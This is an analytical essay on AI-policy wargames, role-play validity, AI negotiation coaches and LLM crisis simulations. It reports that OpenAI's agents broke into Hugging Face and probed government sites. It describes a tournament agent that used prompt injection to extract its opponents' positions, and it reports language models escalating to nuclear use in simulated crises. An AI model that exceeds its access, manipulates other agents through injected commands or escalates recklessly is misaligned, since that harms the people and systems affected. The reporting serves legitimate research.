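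Canada's exercise was longer and less urgent. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a full-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. Their think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), held it with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five scenarios for 2030. In one, AI progress has stalled. In another, AI is advanced but still short of AGI, and society depends on it too heavily. The other three involve superintelligence controlled by several rivals, by one actor or by nobody.

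RAND's players have to react to one week of crisis, while the Canadian participants could compare whole future scenarios and ask which policies would suit each. The Canadian workshop is therefore more useful for strategy than RAND's game, but less useful as crisis practice. One recommendation particularly relevant to middle powers is that, if the leading AI states won't cooperate yet, other governments should prepare agreements that those states could join later. But the organisers drew their main messages from background literature as well as the discussion, so it is hard to tell which conclusions came from the workshop.

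The US Army makes the most direct claim that an AI exercise led to a new programme. In September 2025 the secretary of the Army, Dan Driscoll, hosted an exercise for about 15 chief executives. The exercise launched Project ARIA, according to EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, which was written by the Army's press office. The project aims to bring AI to front-line units, automate parts of budgeting and manage supply chains. In April 2026, 14 senior cybersecurity executives came to the Pentagon for a second exercise, and the Army said it wanted to test promising tools within 30 to 90 days.

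Driscoll had the authority to start a programme, just as Weinberger had the authority to reject war plans after Proud Prophet. But the press office doesn't say what the Army was planning before the executives arrived. The exercises were also meant to speed up the adoption of AI, and the executives led companies that sell technology, so the exercises were unlikely to end in a decision to buy less of it. An earlier draft of the Army's plans would show more clearly what the exercises changed.

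SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* describes a session for members and staff of two US House committees at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In the scenario, set in 2027, China was holding a military exercise around Taiwan while AI-driven attacks disrupted American ports, railways and airports. The players had to choose which networks to defend first and judge the risk of escalation. Legislators can change budgets and laws, but SC Media doesn't mention any such changes resulting from the session.

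There is even less evidence on what players learn. RAND says its games help people refine how they make decisions in a crisis, but gives no figures. Smith and colleagues do not report testing what players knew or believed before and after the game, and nobody appears to have published such a test for any of these exercises. The players' requests show what they thought the government lacked, but many had worked on national security for years and may have already thought so when they arrived.

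In the European sessions, officials lost time deciding whether they were in a crisis, which suggests a simple way to measure what officials learn from rehearsal. Some of them could later play a different scenario, as could a separate group of newcomers, while an observer recorded how long each group took to decide whether it was in a crisis and what it decided. The faster group would not necessarily be better, since it could declare a crisis when there was none, but the comparison would reveal more than another list of capabilities.

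### Rivals in the same room

Exercises with players from different countries are much rarer. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) describes one that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research ran at five regional consultations in 2025. Delegates from many states and some outside experts played officials of a single imaginary country in an escalating conflict. They had two months to buy three military AI systems: one that jams enemy signals, a swarm of surveillance drones, and software that helps commanders make decisions, including about the use of force.

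For each system, every participant could vote for three of ten safeguards. The choice was deliberately difficult because some safeguards conflicted. For example, a buyer that takes over all maintenance can't easily hold the supplier responsible for reliability. For the jamming system, participants favoured reliability, control over maintenance, and access to the training data and test results. They put more weight on regular performance reviews for the drones, and wanted repeated legal reviews for the decision software.

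Afina reports each safeguard's share of all the votes in a region, because attendance varied. Participants each had three votes, which had to go to different safeguards, so even a unanimous choice would get only a third of the votes. A share of 25 per cent means that three-quarters of participants chose that safeguard.

This voting forced players to set priorities, which RAND's format does not. In every region, few delegates gave one of their three votes for the jamming system to a regular audit by an independent third party. They may have had nothing against audits but thought other safeguards mattered more. Still, an auditor hired by the buyer is much less intrusive than an inspector sent by a rival, so negotiators of the Manchester Compact, which proposes independent checks, shouldn't assume that governments will be keen on inspections.

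The delegates discussed the results of the vote, but Afina's account of the method includes no second vote. Voting again would have taken a few minutes and shown whether the discussion had changed anyone's mind. The exercise also put everyone on the buyer's side, so delegates from different countries compared priorities without having to make a deal. The consultations were regional, and US delegates joined the European one, which kept them apart from any Chinese delegates.

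Americans and Chinese have role-played an AI crisis together in at least one unofficial, or "Track 2", dialogue. The participants are academics, retired officers and former officials, many of whom still have contacts in government. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), a former senior American official describes an exercise about two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. One country's weapon hits the other's plane and kills the pilot. The first country says its algorithm made a mistake, and has to prove it.

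The players soon saw that nobody would believe the denial, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Evidence can help only if an innocent government could produce it more easily than a guilty one. In an invented example, the victim's government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the incident was an accident. The two countries have already agreed on how to investigate such incidents, and an investigation would confirm 80 per cent of accidents but mistake 10 per cent of deliberate attacks for accidents. If the investigation reports an accident, the chance that it was one rises from 20 to 67 per cent, which might be enough to delay retaliation.

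According to the official, the exercise was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had preferred to discuss broad principles and now saw that they would have to go into detail. The group later drafted standards for testing military AI, including rules for investigating accidents. The reported change of attitude plausibly influenced those standards, which makes this a notable result for an AI role-play between rivals. But the account comes from one anonymous American describing what the Chinese learned. The Chinese participants may remember it differently, and the official doesn't mention any lesson for the Americans.

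Mixed groups can also discover misunderstandings that a team of Americans playing China would miss. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told DefenseScoop that the two sides misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until they wrote down their definitions. Even the word "system" caused confusion, because the Chinese might say "platform". On another occasion, a Chinese official proposed a 75 per cent safety level and described the remaining risk as "one dead American". He may have been joking. An American playing a Chinese official would probably not have said it, but real negotiators will have to deal with such remarks.

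Participants credit Track 2 talks with results at the highest level. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Shanahan says that years of this unofficial dialogue made possible the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, says the Americans floated ideas for restoring military contacts in Track 2 and then negotiated them through formal channels. Her account is stronger evidence than general praise because she was in government at the time and describes how the ideas reached formal negotiations. But both describe dialogues, and neither mentions a game.

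The same caution applies to the latest agreement. Players in all four Robot Insurgency runs wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI. In September 2026, a Chinese member of another unofficial dialogue proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. VOA reports that later that month, after President Trump met Xi in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents.

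The players asked for a channel and the governments then agreed to one, but no published account links the new channel to any exercise. Governments have known about hotlines since the Cold War, and AI agents had recently broken into real computers, so the governments could have agreed without the game. The dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is also a more plausible influence than the game. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) counts 14 rounds since October 2019.

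The channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. The Green-Land exercise suggests that they also need a way to make these reports believable. In Proud Prophet, both sides explained themselves over a hotline and neither believed the other. An agreed method of investigation, like the one the group in Thailand was drafting, would let the caller offer an investigation as well as a denial.

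## Do players behave as real leaders would?

An official who rehearses reporting an AI incident to Beijing usually does so with a colleague playing China. The official may learn that a frank phone call ends a crisis if the colleague is too trusting, or that calling is pointless if the colleague plays China as impossible to appease. Either lesson could do harm in a real crisis, and the official could not discover from the game that it was wrong.

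Validity is the degree to which behaviour in a game matches what real actors would do. Some lessons hardly depend on it. For example, any player who has secret priorities and sticks to them can help negotiators practise finding out what the other side wants. But a lesson about how a particular government will respond is only as accurate as the player's portrayal of that government.

### Acting out real disputes

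Researchers can test the validity of role-play by having people act out a real conflict whose outcome they don't know, then comparing their decision with the real one. J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School was already doing this in the 1970s, and Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, extended the method.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) begins with a company that regretted ignoring its own role-play. In 1999 the New Zealand government split its electricity generator into three. Contact Energy, a private competitor, had its executives play the managers of the generating companies to see how the companies would trade in the new market. The executives behaved so differently in the game from how they thought competitors would or should behave that they disregarded the results. A Contact manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

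One manager's recollection proves little, but Green also had evidence from experiments based on six real disputes, including a nurses' strike, a fight over revenue between American football players and team owners, and a steel company's argument about buying new plants. Each player received one role and studied it before reading about the dispute. The groups then held formal meetings or private conversations as they liked until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Each group matched its decision to an option on a printed list.

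Other people, mostly students, read about the same disputes and picked the option they thought most likely. Green also emailed 558 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, and 21 supplied forecasts. On average, the role-play groups matched the real decision 64 per cent of the time. The game theorists were right 37 per cent of the time and the people using their own judgement 28 per cent, while picking at random would have been right 27 per cent of the time.

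Some critics replied that game theorists might do better on other kinds of conflict. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore added three disputes of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict: an employee's grievance about pay, a telephone company takeover, and a 1975 confrontation in which Iraq and Syria massed troops over access to the Euphrates. He also dropped one of the original six conflicts. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the remaining eight.

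| Conflict | Random choice | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists against their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel plant investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
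| Iraq and Syria's water dispute | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, conflict practitioners and others to estimate how accurate each method would be. The median guess was 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-play. But the game theorists did no better than students using their own judgement, and the more experienced game theorists did no better than their junior colleagues.

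A single role-play group was still wrong 38 per cent of the time, a high error rate for an organisation that can run only one game. Running several groups helped. Green found that their most common decision was right in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the artists' protest, where the government gave in to the demands. Only four of the 14 groups predicted this, although nearly all the others chose something similar. More groups would probably also have come close without being right, because whatever misled the first 14 would have misled them too.

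### Standing in the other side's shoes

In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong tested the common advice that negotiators should imagine themselves in the other side's position. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year university students to think about how each party in a conflict would see the situation, and then to predict the parties' decisions. Across nine conflicts, the naval students were right 31 per cent of the time and the university students 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time.

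This is a problem for exercises like RAND's Two Moonshots, in which a committee discusses what China will do but nobody plays China. The committee members are doing much the same as the naval students. They might get a better forecast from a second group given instructions for playing China, even if nobody in that group was a China expert.

Green's explanation is that role-play is more realistic. A person thinking alone has to simplify a conflict in which each side keeps reacting to the other, while players actually react to each other. Players may also feel the same emotions as the people they represent. The nurses went on strike partly out of anger that their managers had offered other staff much more, and a player who receives the same offer may get angry too. George Wright, another forecasting researcher, suggested a different explanation, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University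 Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post about his commentary. Everyone has experienced conflict, but people may not see how their experience is relevant until they are in a role-play. If Wright is correct, older players and people who have negotiated before should predict better than students.

### How far to trust these results

Green chose eight conflicts that were easy to find information about, and he accepts that the sample is small and that he can't show it is typical. Most of the conflicts are about pay or business, and only one is between governments. In that one, nine of ten groups correctly predicted that Syria would release more water, but one success is a weak basis for conclusions about nuclear powers.

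The printed lists made the task easier than a real forecast. In six of the eight conflicts, Green or Armstrong compiled the list of options after the dispute was over. Players also knew about the list before they began, so they may have considered decisions they would not have thought of themselves. The lists can't explain why role-play beat the other methods, because everyone chose from the same options. But a government facing a crisis has no such list, so its role-players would probably be right less often than Green's.

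The dispute that Green dropped in 2005 is a more awkward problem. It concerned a drug company's board deciding what to do about a product called Panalba, and game theorists predicted the decision better than role-players did, by 84 per cent to 76. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued for excluding it because no one played the drug's consumers, so the two sides never interacted. His reason is fair, since he had already proposed that role-play best suits conflicts with interaction. Still, the exclusion removed the only conflict that game theorists had predicted better than role-players, and it cut the game theorists' average from 37 per cent to 28.

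Armstrong also answered reviewers who thought the samples were too small or feared that participants had behaved as the researchers hoped. He pointed out that most of the design's biases favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered, knew that Green would publish their names and could take as long as they liked. These are good answers, but Armstrong was not neutral. He and his colleagues had collected three-quarters of the role-play results in Green's first paper. With the editor's permission, he had also told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to reviewers. Armstrong wanted somebody who believed in game theory to repeat the work.

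The experiments tested game theorists' judgment more than game theory itself. Green found no sign that the theorists had built formal models, and they spent only about 40 minutes on each forecast. According to the same blog post, Gary Bolton argued that writing a good role-play already requires some knowledge of game theory, because somebody has to work out who the parties are and what each can do. Bolton's point matters for anyone who uses Green's results to defend AI games. Green based his role sheets on journalists' accounts or interviews with people who had taken part in the real events, so the sheets probably described each side's aims accurately, and students who played from them reached fairly accurate outcomes. If the designer of an AI game misunderstands what Beijing wants, the player representing China will follow mistaken instructions.

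### When officials and students play the same game

In the nurses' dispute, Green could compare students with ten experienced union negotiators, managers and mediators, who played in two groups. Neither group had reached an agreement after an hour and a half, although most of the other groups had finished within an hour. When Green asked what they would eventually have decided, both groups chose the real settlement, as did 16 of the other 20 groups.

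This is no more than a hint, since there were only two experienced groups. The less experienced players reached the right outcome but may have reached it too easily. A diplomat who practised with them could come away with a sound idea of the final deal but underestimate how long it would take, or how many times the other side would walk out first.

Stand-ins can also make different choices from the leaders they represent. When researchers gave a counterterrorism problem to military officers and to students at an American public university, over 90 per cent of the officers recommended doing something, while more than a third of the students recommended doing nothing. The officers were also more willing to settle for a good enough option, while the students were more inclined to look for the best one. A crisis game played by students could therefore make restraint look more likely than it is.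 Yet in the Cold War games that Reid Pauly examined, officials and strategists were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than players from outside the elite. The two results are compatible, since most ways of doing something fall far short of nuclear war, but they mean that a facilitator can't correct for student players by assuming they are always too gentle.

Expertise seems to make less difference when people only have to predict. In another comparison by Green and Armstrong, described in INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, experts predicted 32 per cent of decisions correctly and undergraduates 29 per cent. These experts were forecasting what other people would do, while the military officers were deciding what to do themselves, so the result doesn't show that inviting experts to play is pointless. A retired Chinese diplomat might be no better than a student at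 guessing Beijing's next move, and still play Beijing more convincingly.

A further difficulty is that nobody has experience of governing advanced AI. *Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (2019), a presentation on military gaming, points out that newer concepts have fewer experts, and that games fill up with players who wrongly believe they are experts. It recommends limiting the number of new concepts in a game, using the same core players repeatedly and perhaps testing people's knowledge when they register. AI games tend to do the opposite. Intelligence Rising, for example, introduces new technologies every turn, usually to first-time players.

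Designers can also reduce caricature by inventing countries. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes the International Crisis War Game, in which experts on nuclear and cyber issues spend three hours as the cabinet of a fictional state. Players tend to caricature scenarios that look like the real world, so a made-up opponent can make them think harder about its interests. But the opponent follows a script, which lets researchers compare many groups but means players never face an adversary who surprises them. The book calls this tradeoff a "trilemma" because a designer who wants useful data has to give up some realism or engagement.

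For training, it is usually worth giving up the data, because an official needs to meet somebody who can refuse, misunderstand or change the subject, as the Chinese participants did in the unofficial talks with Americans. If real counterparts are unavailable, the best stand-in is probably someone who has negotiated with them recently, with a role sheet that a second specialist has checked. The stand-in could also be a language model. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), for example, compared experts with language models in the same simulated US–China crisis.

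The stakes would be unrealistic even if every player were a minister. Players risk little by being bold in what the UK Ministry of Defence calls a "safe-to-fail" environment, so a minister's boldness in a game is poor evidence that they would be bold in office. The nuclear games suggest that some officials stay cautious anyway, perhaps because their colleagues are watching.

### Experience, or the designer's assumptions?

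In *Why Wargaming Works*, one of the best-known cases for wargames, Peter Perla and Ed McGrady argue that players live through a story in which their own decisions matter, and so absorb its lessons much as they would those of real experience. Edward Parson's essay *What Can You Learn from a Game?* is about policy problems too complex to model fully, such as climate change. A game can reveal connections and options in these problems, which people then have to examine by other means.

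Gartenstein-Ross and Urban, in *Utopia or Oblivion*, make a similar case for games about the future. In a 2021 game from their project, hosted by Canada's defence department and Johns Hopkins University, teams made decisions set in 2026 and then jumped to 2036. The players had to live with the results of their earlier decisions, which few officials have to do in a real job. Gartenstein-Ross and Urban want games to widen people's sense of what could happen, and say that good thinking about the future does not have to produce accurate forecasts.

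Robert Rubel, who taught at the US Naval War College, raised the opposite concern in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*. Every game simplifies, and players can mistake a product of the simplification for a fact about war. Curry's findings in *Professional wargaming* (2020) give this concern some support. He reviewed a sample of declassified games, from British War Office rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine, and found significant errors. The professionals who played these games presumably trusted them at the time. Curry still thinks games are valuable and hopes that finding the old mistakes will help designers make better ones.

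Perla and McGrady's argument makes Rubel's concern more serious. If people absorb a game as if it were experience, they will also absorb its errors, and those errors will be hard to correct because people trust their own experience.

Asking who decided each result can help separate knowledge from assumption. Dice rolls and rulings mostly reflect what the designer or facilitator already believed. But Contact Energy's executives chose their own trades and contradicted their own beliefs in doing so, so they can't have been repeating what they already thought. Surprises like this are the results most worth investigating after a game, but also the easiest to dismiss, as the executives found.

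### Games meant to raise concern

Some AI games are partly meant to persuade. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say openly that raising awareness of catastrophic risk is one of Intelligence Rising's purposes. There is nothing dishonest about this, just as there is nothing dishonest about using a fire drill to make people take fire seriously. But a fire drill is not evidence that the building will burn down. It is a problem when organisers write a danger into a game, watch players encounter it, and then report it as something the game revealed.

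Organisers can bias a game without changing its rules, because they decide which year it begins, which actors are included, what bad news arrives in the second turn and whom to invite. People who already worry about AI are more likely to accept an invitation to a game about losing control of it, and their reactions then become part of the evidence about how "players" behave.

A game's sponsor also has influence over it. A charity that wants governments to slow AI down may prefer a game in which racing ends in disaster, while a defence contractor or an AI company may prefer one in which the side that hesitates loses. An official should therefore ask whether the sponsor's preferred policy can fail in the game, and whether it ever has. In FMC's merger game it did fail, even though the head of the company kept ordering replays.

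Defenders of these games reply that open rules and repeated runs expose bias. Open rules do help. For example, Intelligence Rising's designers published enough of theirs for outsiders to see which results, such as electoral disruption, were built in. The facilitator's rulings are harder to inspect, because they depend on judgement and few organisers publish them.

Repeating a game helps less than people tend to assume. An article in Small Wars Journal explains that replaying a battle shows which outcomes are more likely, but the results may still be biased if the game leaves out something essential. If a designer gives each AI system a 70 per cent chance of being safe, about 30 per cent of systems will fail over a thousand games. That result would be consistent, but it would still be the designer's original guess. A milder example is Green's case of the artists' protest, in which group after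 group made much the same mistake.

To find a bias in a game, someone has to change the suspected rule and play again, or compare the game with real events. The article suggests using a historical battle with a known outcome. An AI game could use a real decision by a technology company, disguised, as Green disguised his conflicts, so that players don't recognise it. A sceptic of catastrophic AI risk could also write the roles and make the rulings for half of the games. If players in those games still raced, broke treaties and ignored warnings, the designers' opinions would be a much less likely explanation for that behaviour.

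### OpenAI's pause

No team in the Intelligence Rising study delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, but in 2026 OpenAI halted some of its training twice. This contrast alone does not show that the players were more reckless than real companies are.

OpenAI announced the first halt in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The second halt covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to the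 company's November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the second halt to agents behaving unexpectedly.

OpenAI paused development, whereas the finding from the game is about deployment. A team that refuses to delay at the end of Intelligence Rising has a finished system that could win it the game. OpenAI stopped work on models that were still being trained or tested, and no one suggested that they would transform society. Some players also paused development before the final stage, so OpenAI's pauses resemble the players' behaviour at least as much as they contradict the finding.

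The game's two-year turns are also too long to show a pause as short as the one in September, which lasted 11 days, or about 1.5 per cent of a turn. A player who announced an 11-day halt would lose no research or position, and the facilitator would probably move on. To delay in a way that affects the game, a team has to give up roughly a whole turn while its rivals continue.

Real companies also have reasons to pause that players don't. When Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) covered the first halt, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. A company preparing to do that may want to avoid an embarrassing accident or looking as if it has lost control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the halt as what the company had always promised to do if capabilities outpaced safety work. He may well have meant it, but outsiders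 couldn't tell whether the company had paused for that reason or because its lawyers insisted.

Anthropic, meanwhile, said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Someone convinced by the game could see this as a rival racing ahead while the leader hesitates. It could equally mean that Anthropic had better safeguards or had not had the same accident. The game's designers could explain almost any combination of announcements afterwards, which is a reason to distrust such explanations.

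The small number of cases is another problem. Even if the games were a perfect guide to real companies, zero delays in about 40 games would be compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 7 per cent, so one real delay would be unusual but possible. Outsiders also can't calculate the rate among real companies, because they hear about pauses much more often than about meetings where a company considered pausing and decided to carry on.

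A game's forecast can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. Gartenstein-Ross and Urban cite Pentagon wargames that reportedly forecast a successful Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If China invaded and failed, the games might still have been sound, because they could have prompted Taiwan and its allies to prepare. AI companies hosted four of the games in the Intelligence Rising study, and a player who remembered one of them might have argued for a pause years later, though no published evidence suggests that this happened at OpenAI. Designers could also misuse this argument to excuse any forecast that turned out wrong.

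A much harder test of the game would be a company that had finished a system it believed to be transformative, had a specific worry about its safety and knew that a competitor was months behind. If the company held the system back long enough to lose its lead, the players' behaviour would look like a poor guide to real leaders. If it released the system anyway, that would be some evidence that the players behave realistically, though from only one case.

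## Can AI models serve as opponents, coaches or referees?

Role-play takes a lot of people to run. Each learner needs a counterpart who has studied a role, somebody has to notice the learner's mistakes, and in a crisis game somebody has to decide what each move leads to. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could take over much of this work. A diplomat could rehearse with one before a summit, at any hour and as often as needed. A teacher with 20 pairs can listen to only one or two at a time, while a model can comment on every transcript. A model can also rule within seconds on an improvised move that human referees would need a break to discuss.

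An AI coach is useful if the people it coaches get better results, even if it has no knowledge of diplomacy. The other two roles are harder to fill, because an opponent has to react roughly as a person would and a referee has to make rulings that players find believable.

### A coach for haggling

In *ACE*, Shea, Kallala and colleagues (2024) at Columbia University judged an AI negotiation coach, also called ACE, by the prices its users later paid. They recorded business students negotiating over used cars, listed eight common mistakes with expert help, and built software to look for them. Some of the checks are simple arithmetic. If a buyer who can pay at most $13,000 has offered $11,000, ACE takes the midpoint, $12,000, and treats any new offer at or above it as too high. It then explains the mistake and rewrites the buyer's sentence.

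In the experiment, 374 people bargained online as buyers against the same AI seller, first over a used car and then over a summer sublet. Between the two negotiations, some received ACE's feedback, some received comments generated by a different AI method, and some received no feedback. Nobody received feedback during the second negotiation.

| Feedback after the first deal | Average price of the car | Average price of the sublet |
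|---|---|---|
| ACE | $12,891 | $7,528 |
| Other AI method | $12,889 | $7,751 |
| None | $12,948 | $7,827 |

The three groups performed about equally at first, but the ACE group then paid about 4 per cent less for the sublet than people who had received no feedback. The other feedback method had improved AI negotiators in earlier research but had no detectable effect on people. General comments from a chatbot may therefore help people much less than a list of specific mistakes that teachers have agreed on.

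The gain carried over to a new item and did not depend on having the coach present. But the whole study took about 40 minutes, and the same bot played the seller both times. The bot's design may also explain some of the gain. The bot ran on GPT-4, which tended to give in too easily, so the programmers gave it a secret minimum price that started high and fell as the conversation went on. A buyer could therefore get a better price just by talking for longer. The ACE group bargained for longer in the second negotiation, which Shea and colleagues take as a sign that the group had learned to persist. That may well be true, but a human seller might have lost patience.

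ACE also teaches only price haggling. Thompson found that starting with haggling can leave people worse at finding joint gains, so a ministry should be wary of using ACE first.

### When a handbook does better

*Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested a more ambitious coach called Trucey. It advises people on a difficult conversation with their boss, such as asking for time off, and then plays the boss so that they can rehearse. The researchers assigned 134 people to Trucey, 66 to ordinary ChatGPT and 67 to a written handbook based on negotiation theory.

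Trucey reduced fear slightly more than ChatGPT. But people who read the handbook felt more capable than users of either AI, and found the handbook easier to use. In interviews, people said the AI's advice came in fragments, while they could look through the whole handbook and decide what mattered to them. *AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026), a follow-up from the same project, reports that the results "did not go the way we expected". It explains that people wanted an overview before specific guidance, but Trucey's turn-by-turn advice reversed that order.

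Duddu and colleagues did not have people negotiate. They measured only how people felt, which is a poor guide to how well they bargain. Still, the result suggests that a delegation could prepare by first reading a good briefing, then using the AI only to practise the conversations its members dread.

Some tools advise people during the negotiation itself. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of bargaining among several parties, groups with an AI coach scored an average of 0.563, compared with 0.537 for groups without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51). Groups whose members could delegate the bargaining to an AI scored 0.621, but this improvement was also not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. These averages may hide large benefits for some people. *Not My Truce* (2026), which looks at personality, notes that nobody yet knows which users need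 structured advice and which need open-ended conversation.

Most of these tests also leave out changes in the situation partway through a negotiation, which diplomats face constantly. *Strategic Adaptation Under Contextual Change* (Urmi, 2026) describes a task that could test whether a coach helps people adapt to such changes. Fifty pairs negotiated a job offer by text over six rounds. After the third round, one person in each pair learned that their best alternative to a deal (BATNA) had improved, and the other person was not told.

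The negotiators then became less flexible, and the share of positional, self-serving behaviour rose by 10 percentage points. Those who lost more flexibility reported worse rapport with their counterpart, even after allowing for the deal they got. Those who had started as the most cooperative tended to lose the most flexibility. Something similar could happen in AI talks if one country's company announced a breakthrough overnight. Urmi did not test a coach. However, a coach that could keep both sides looking for trades after such a shock would be more useful to a foreign ministry than one that corrects opening offers.

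Business schools already use AI as a negotiating partner. ASU News' *AI is transforming negotiation training for the next global leaders* (2025) describes a bot at Arizona State University's Thunderbird school that negotiates with students and then grades them. In *PieArena* (2026), students bargained against AI agents in class and for their final assignment, and more than 92 per cent of the completed sessions ended in a deal. That rate doesn't show that the students learned anything, since a generous counterpart would produce it too.

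Grading also assumes that somebody knows the right answer. People who tried *FaciliTrain* (2026), an AI tool for training discussion facilitators, objected to its multiple-choice test because "there is no single right way to facilitate", and its designers changed the test to accept several answers. Students can also challenge an AI's advice. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), trainee therapists compared the AI's suggested replies with their own and argued about which were better. They may learn more from arguing than from the suggestions themselves, and a negotiation class could easily copy the exercise.

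Neither Shea and colleagues nor Duddu and colleagues had people negotiate with another person afterwards or checked whether the benefits lasted for weeks. The evidence therefore supports AI coaching as a cheap supplement to practice with human partners, but not yet as a replacement.

### A tournament of AI negotiators

In 2025, researchers at MIT held a competition that shows which tactics work when AI systems bargain with each other. The 253 entrants wrote instructions for a language model, and each resulting agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) analysed about 120,000 of these negotiations in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, and the later published version covers more than 180,000.

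Agents instructed to be friendly and understanding did better overall, mainly because they reached more deals, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. In the deals they reached, warm agents claimed less of the value and dominant agents claimed more. To take an invented example, suppose a warm agent earns 55 points per deal and closes 90 per cent of its negotiations, while a cold one earns 65 points but closes only 70 per cent. If a failed negotiation is worth nothing, the warm agent averages 49.5 points per negotiation and the cold one 45.5.

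The same reasoning applies to a treaty that both governments badly need. Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, points out that it applies less when one side is desperate, because that side may keep negotiating however rudely the other behaves. The competition also can't prove that warmth caused the better results, because entrants chose their own instructions, and those who thought of being friendly may have written better instructions in other ways.

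The best agent overall prepared before making an offer. Its instructions were to rank its goals, put a value on each issue, set its limits, consider what the other side wanted and compare several strategies. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations and scored near the top for creating value, claiming value and leaving a good impression. Negotiation teachers have recommended the same steps for decades, but people often skip some of them under time pressure. A delegation could have an AI system work through these steps and then challenge the answers.

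The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. Its counterparts rated it among the worst agents to deal with. A person would refuse such a request, so a tactic that works against an AI system may not work on a diplomat.

Some of the lessons may apply to negotiations with people. The researchers also had 259 people negotiate with the agents, and the impressions agents made on people and on other AI systems were moderately correlated (0.54). But these impressions were of how pleasant an agent seemed, and the researchers were still collecting data on how well the agents performed against people.

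### Nuclear crises without people

A language model can also play a rival government, though researchers were worried about this use from the start. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to the scenario's wording.

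*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises both studies and reports longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The chosen action could differ from the announced one.

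At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, and in two of those cases the model had chosen a lesser step that the game's random accidents then escalated. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one.

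Human players in the Cold War games, by contrast, rarely used nuclear weapons. Payne considers whether machines lack the human fear of nuclear war, but the difference may also come from his rules, which rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had taken the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Because one side's gain was always the other's loss, no deal could leave both sides with more, and a model that made a concession would usually have lost ground. This makes the game a poor exercise for negotiators.

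Deadlines also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, because no scenario was played both with and without a deadline. Even so, an organiser who tested a model in a relaxed game could badly misjudge how it would behave in a tense one.

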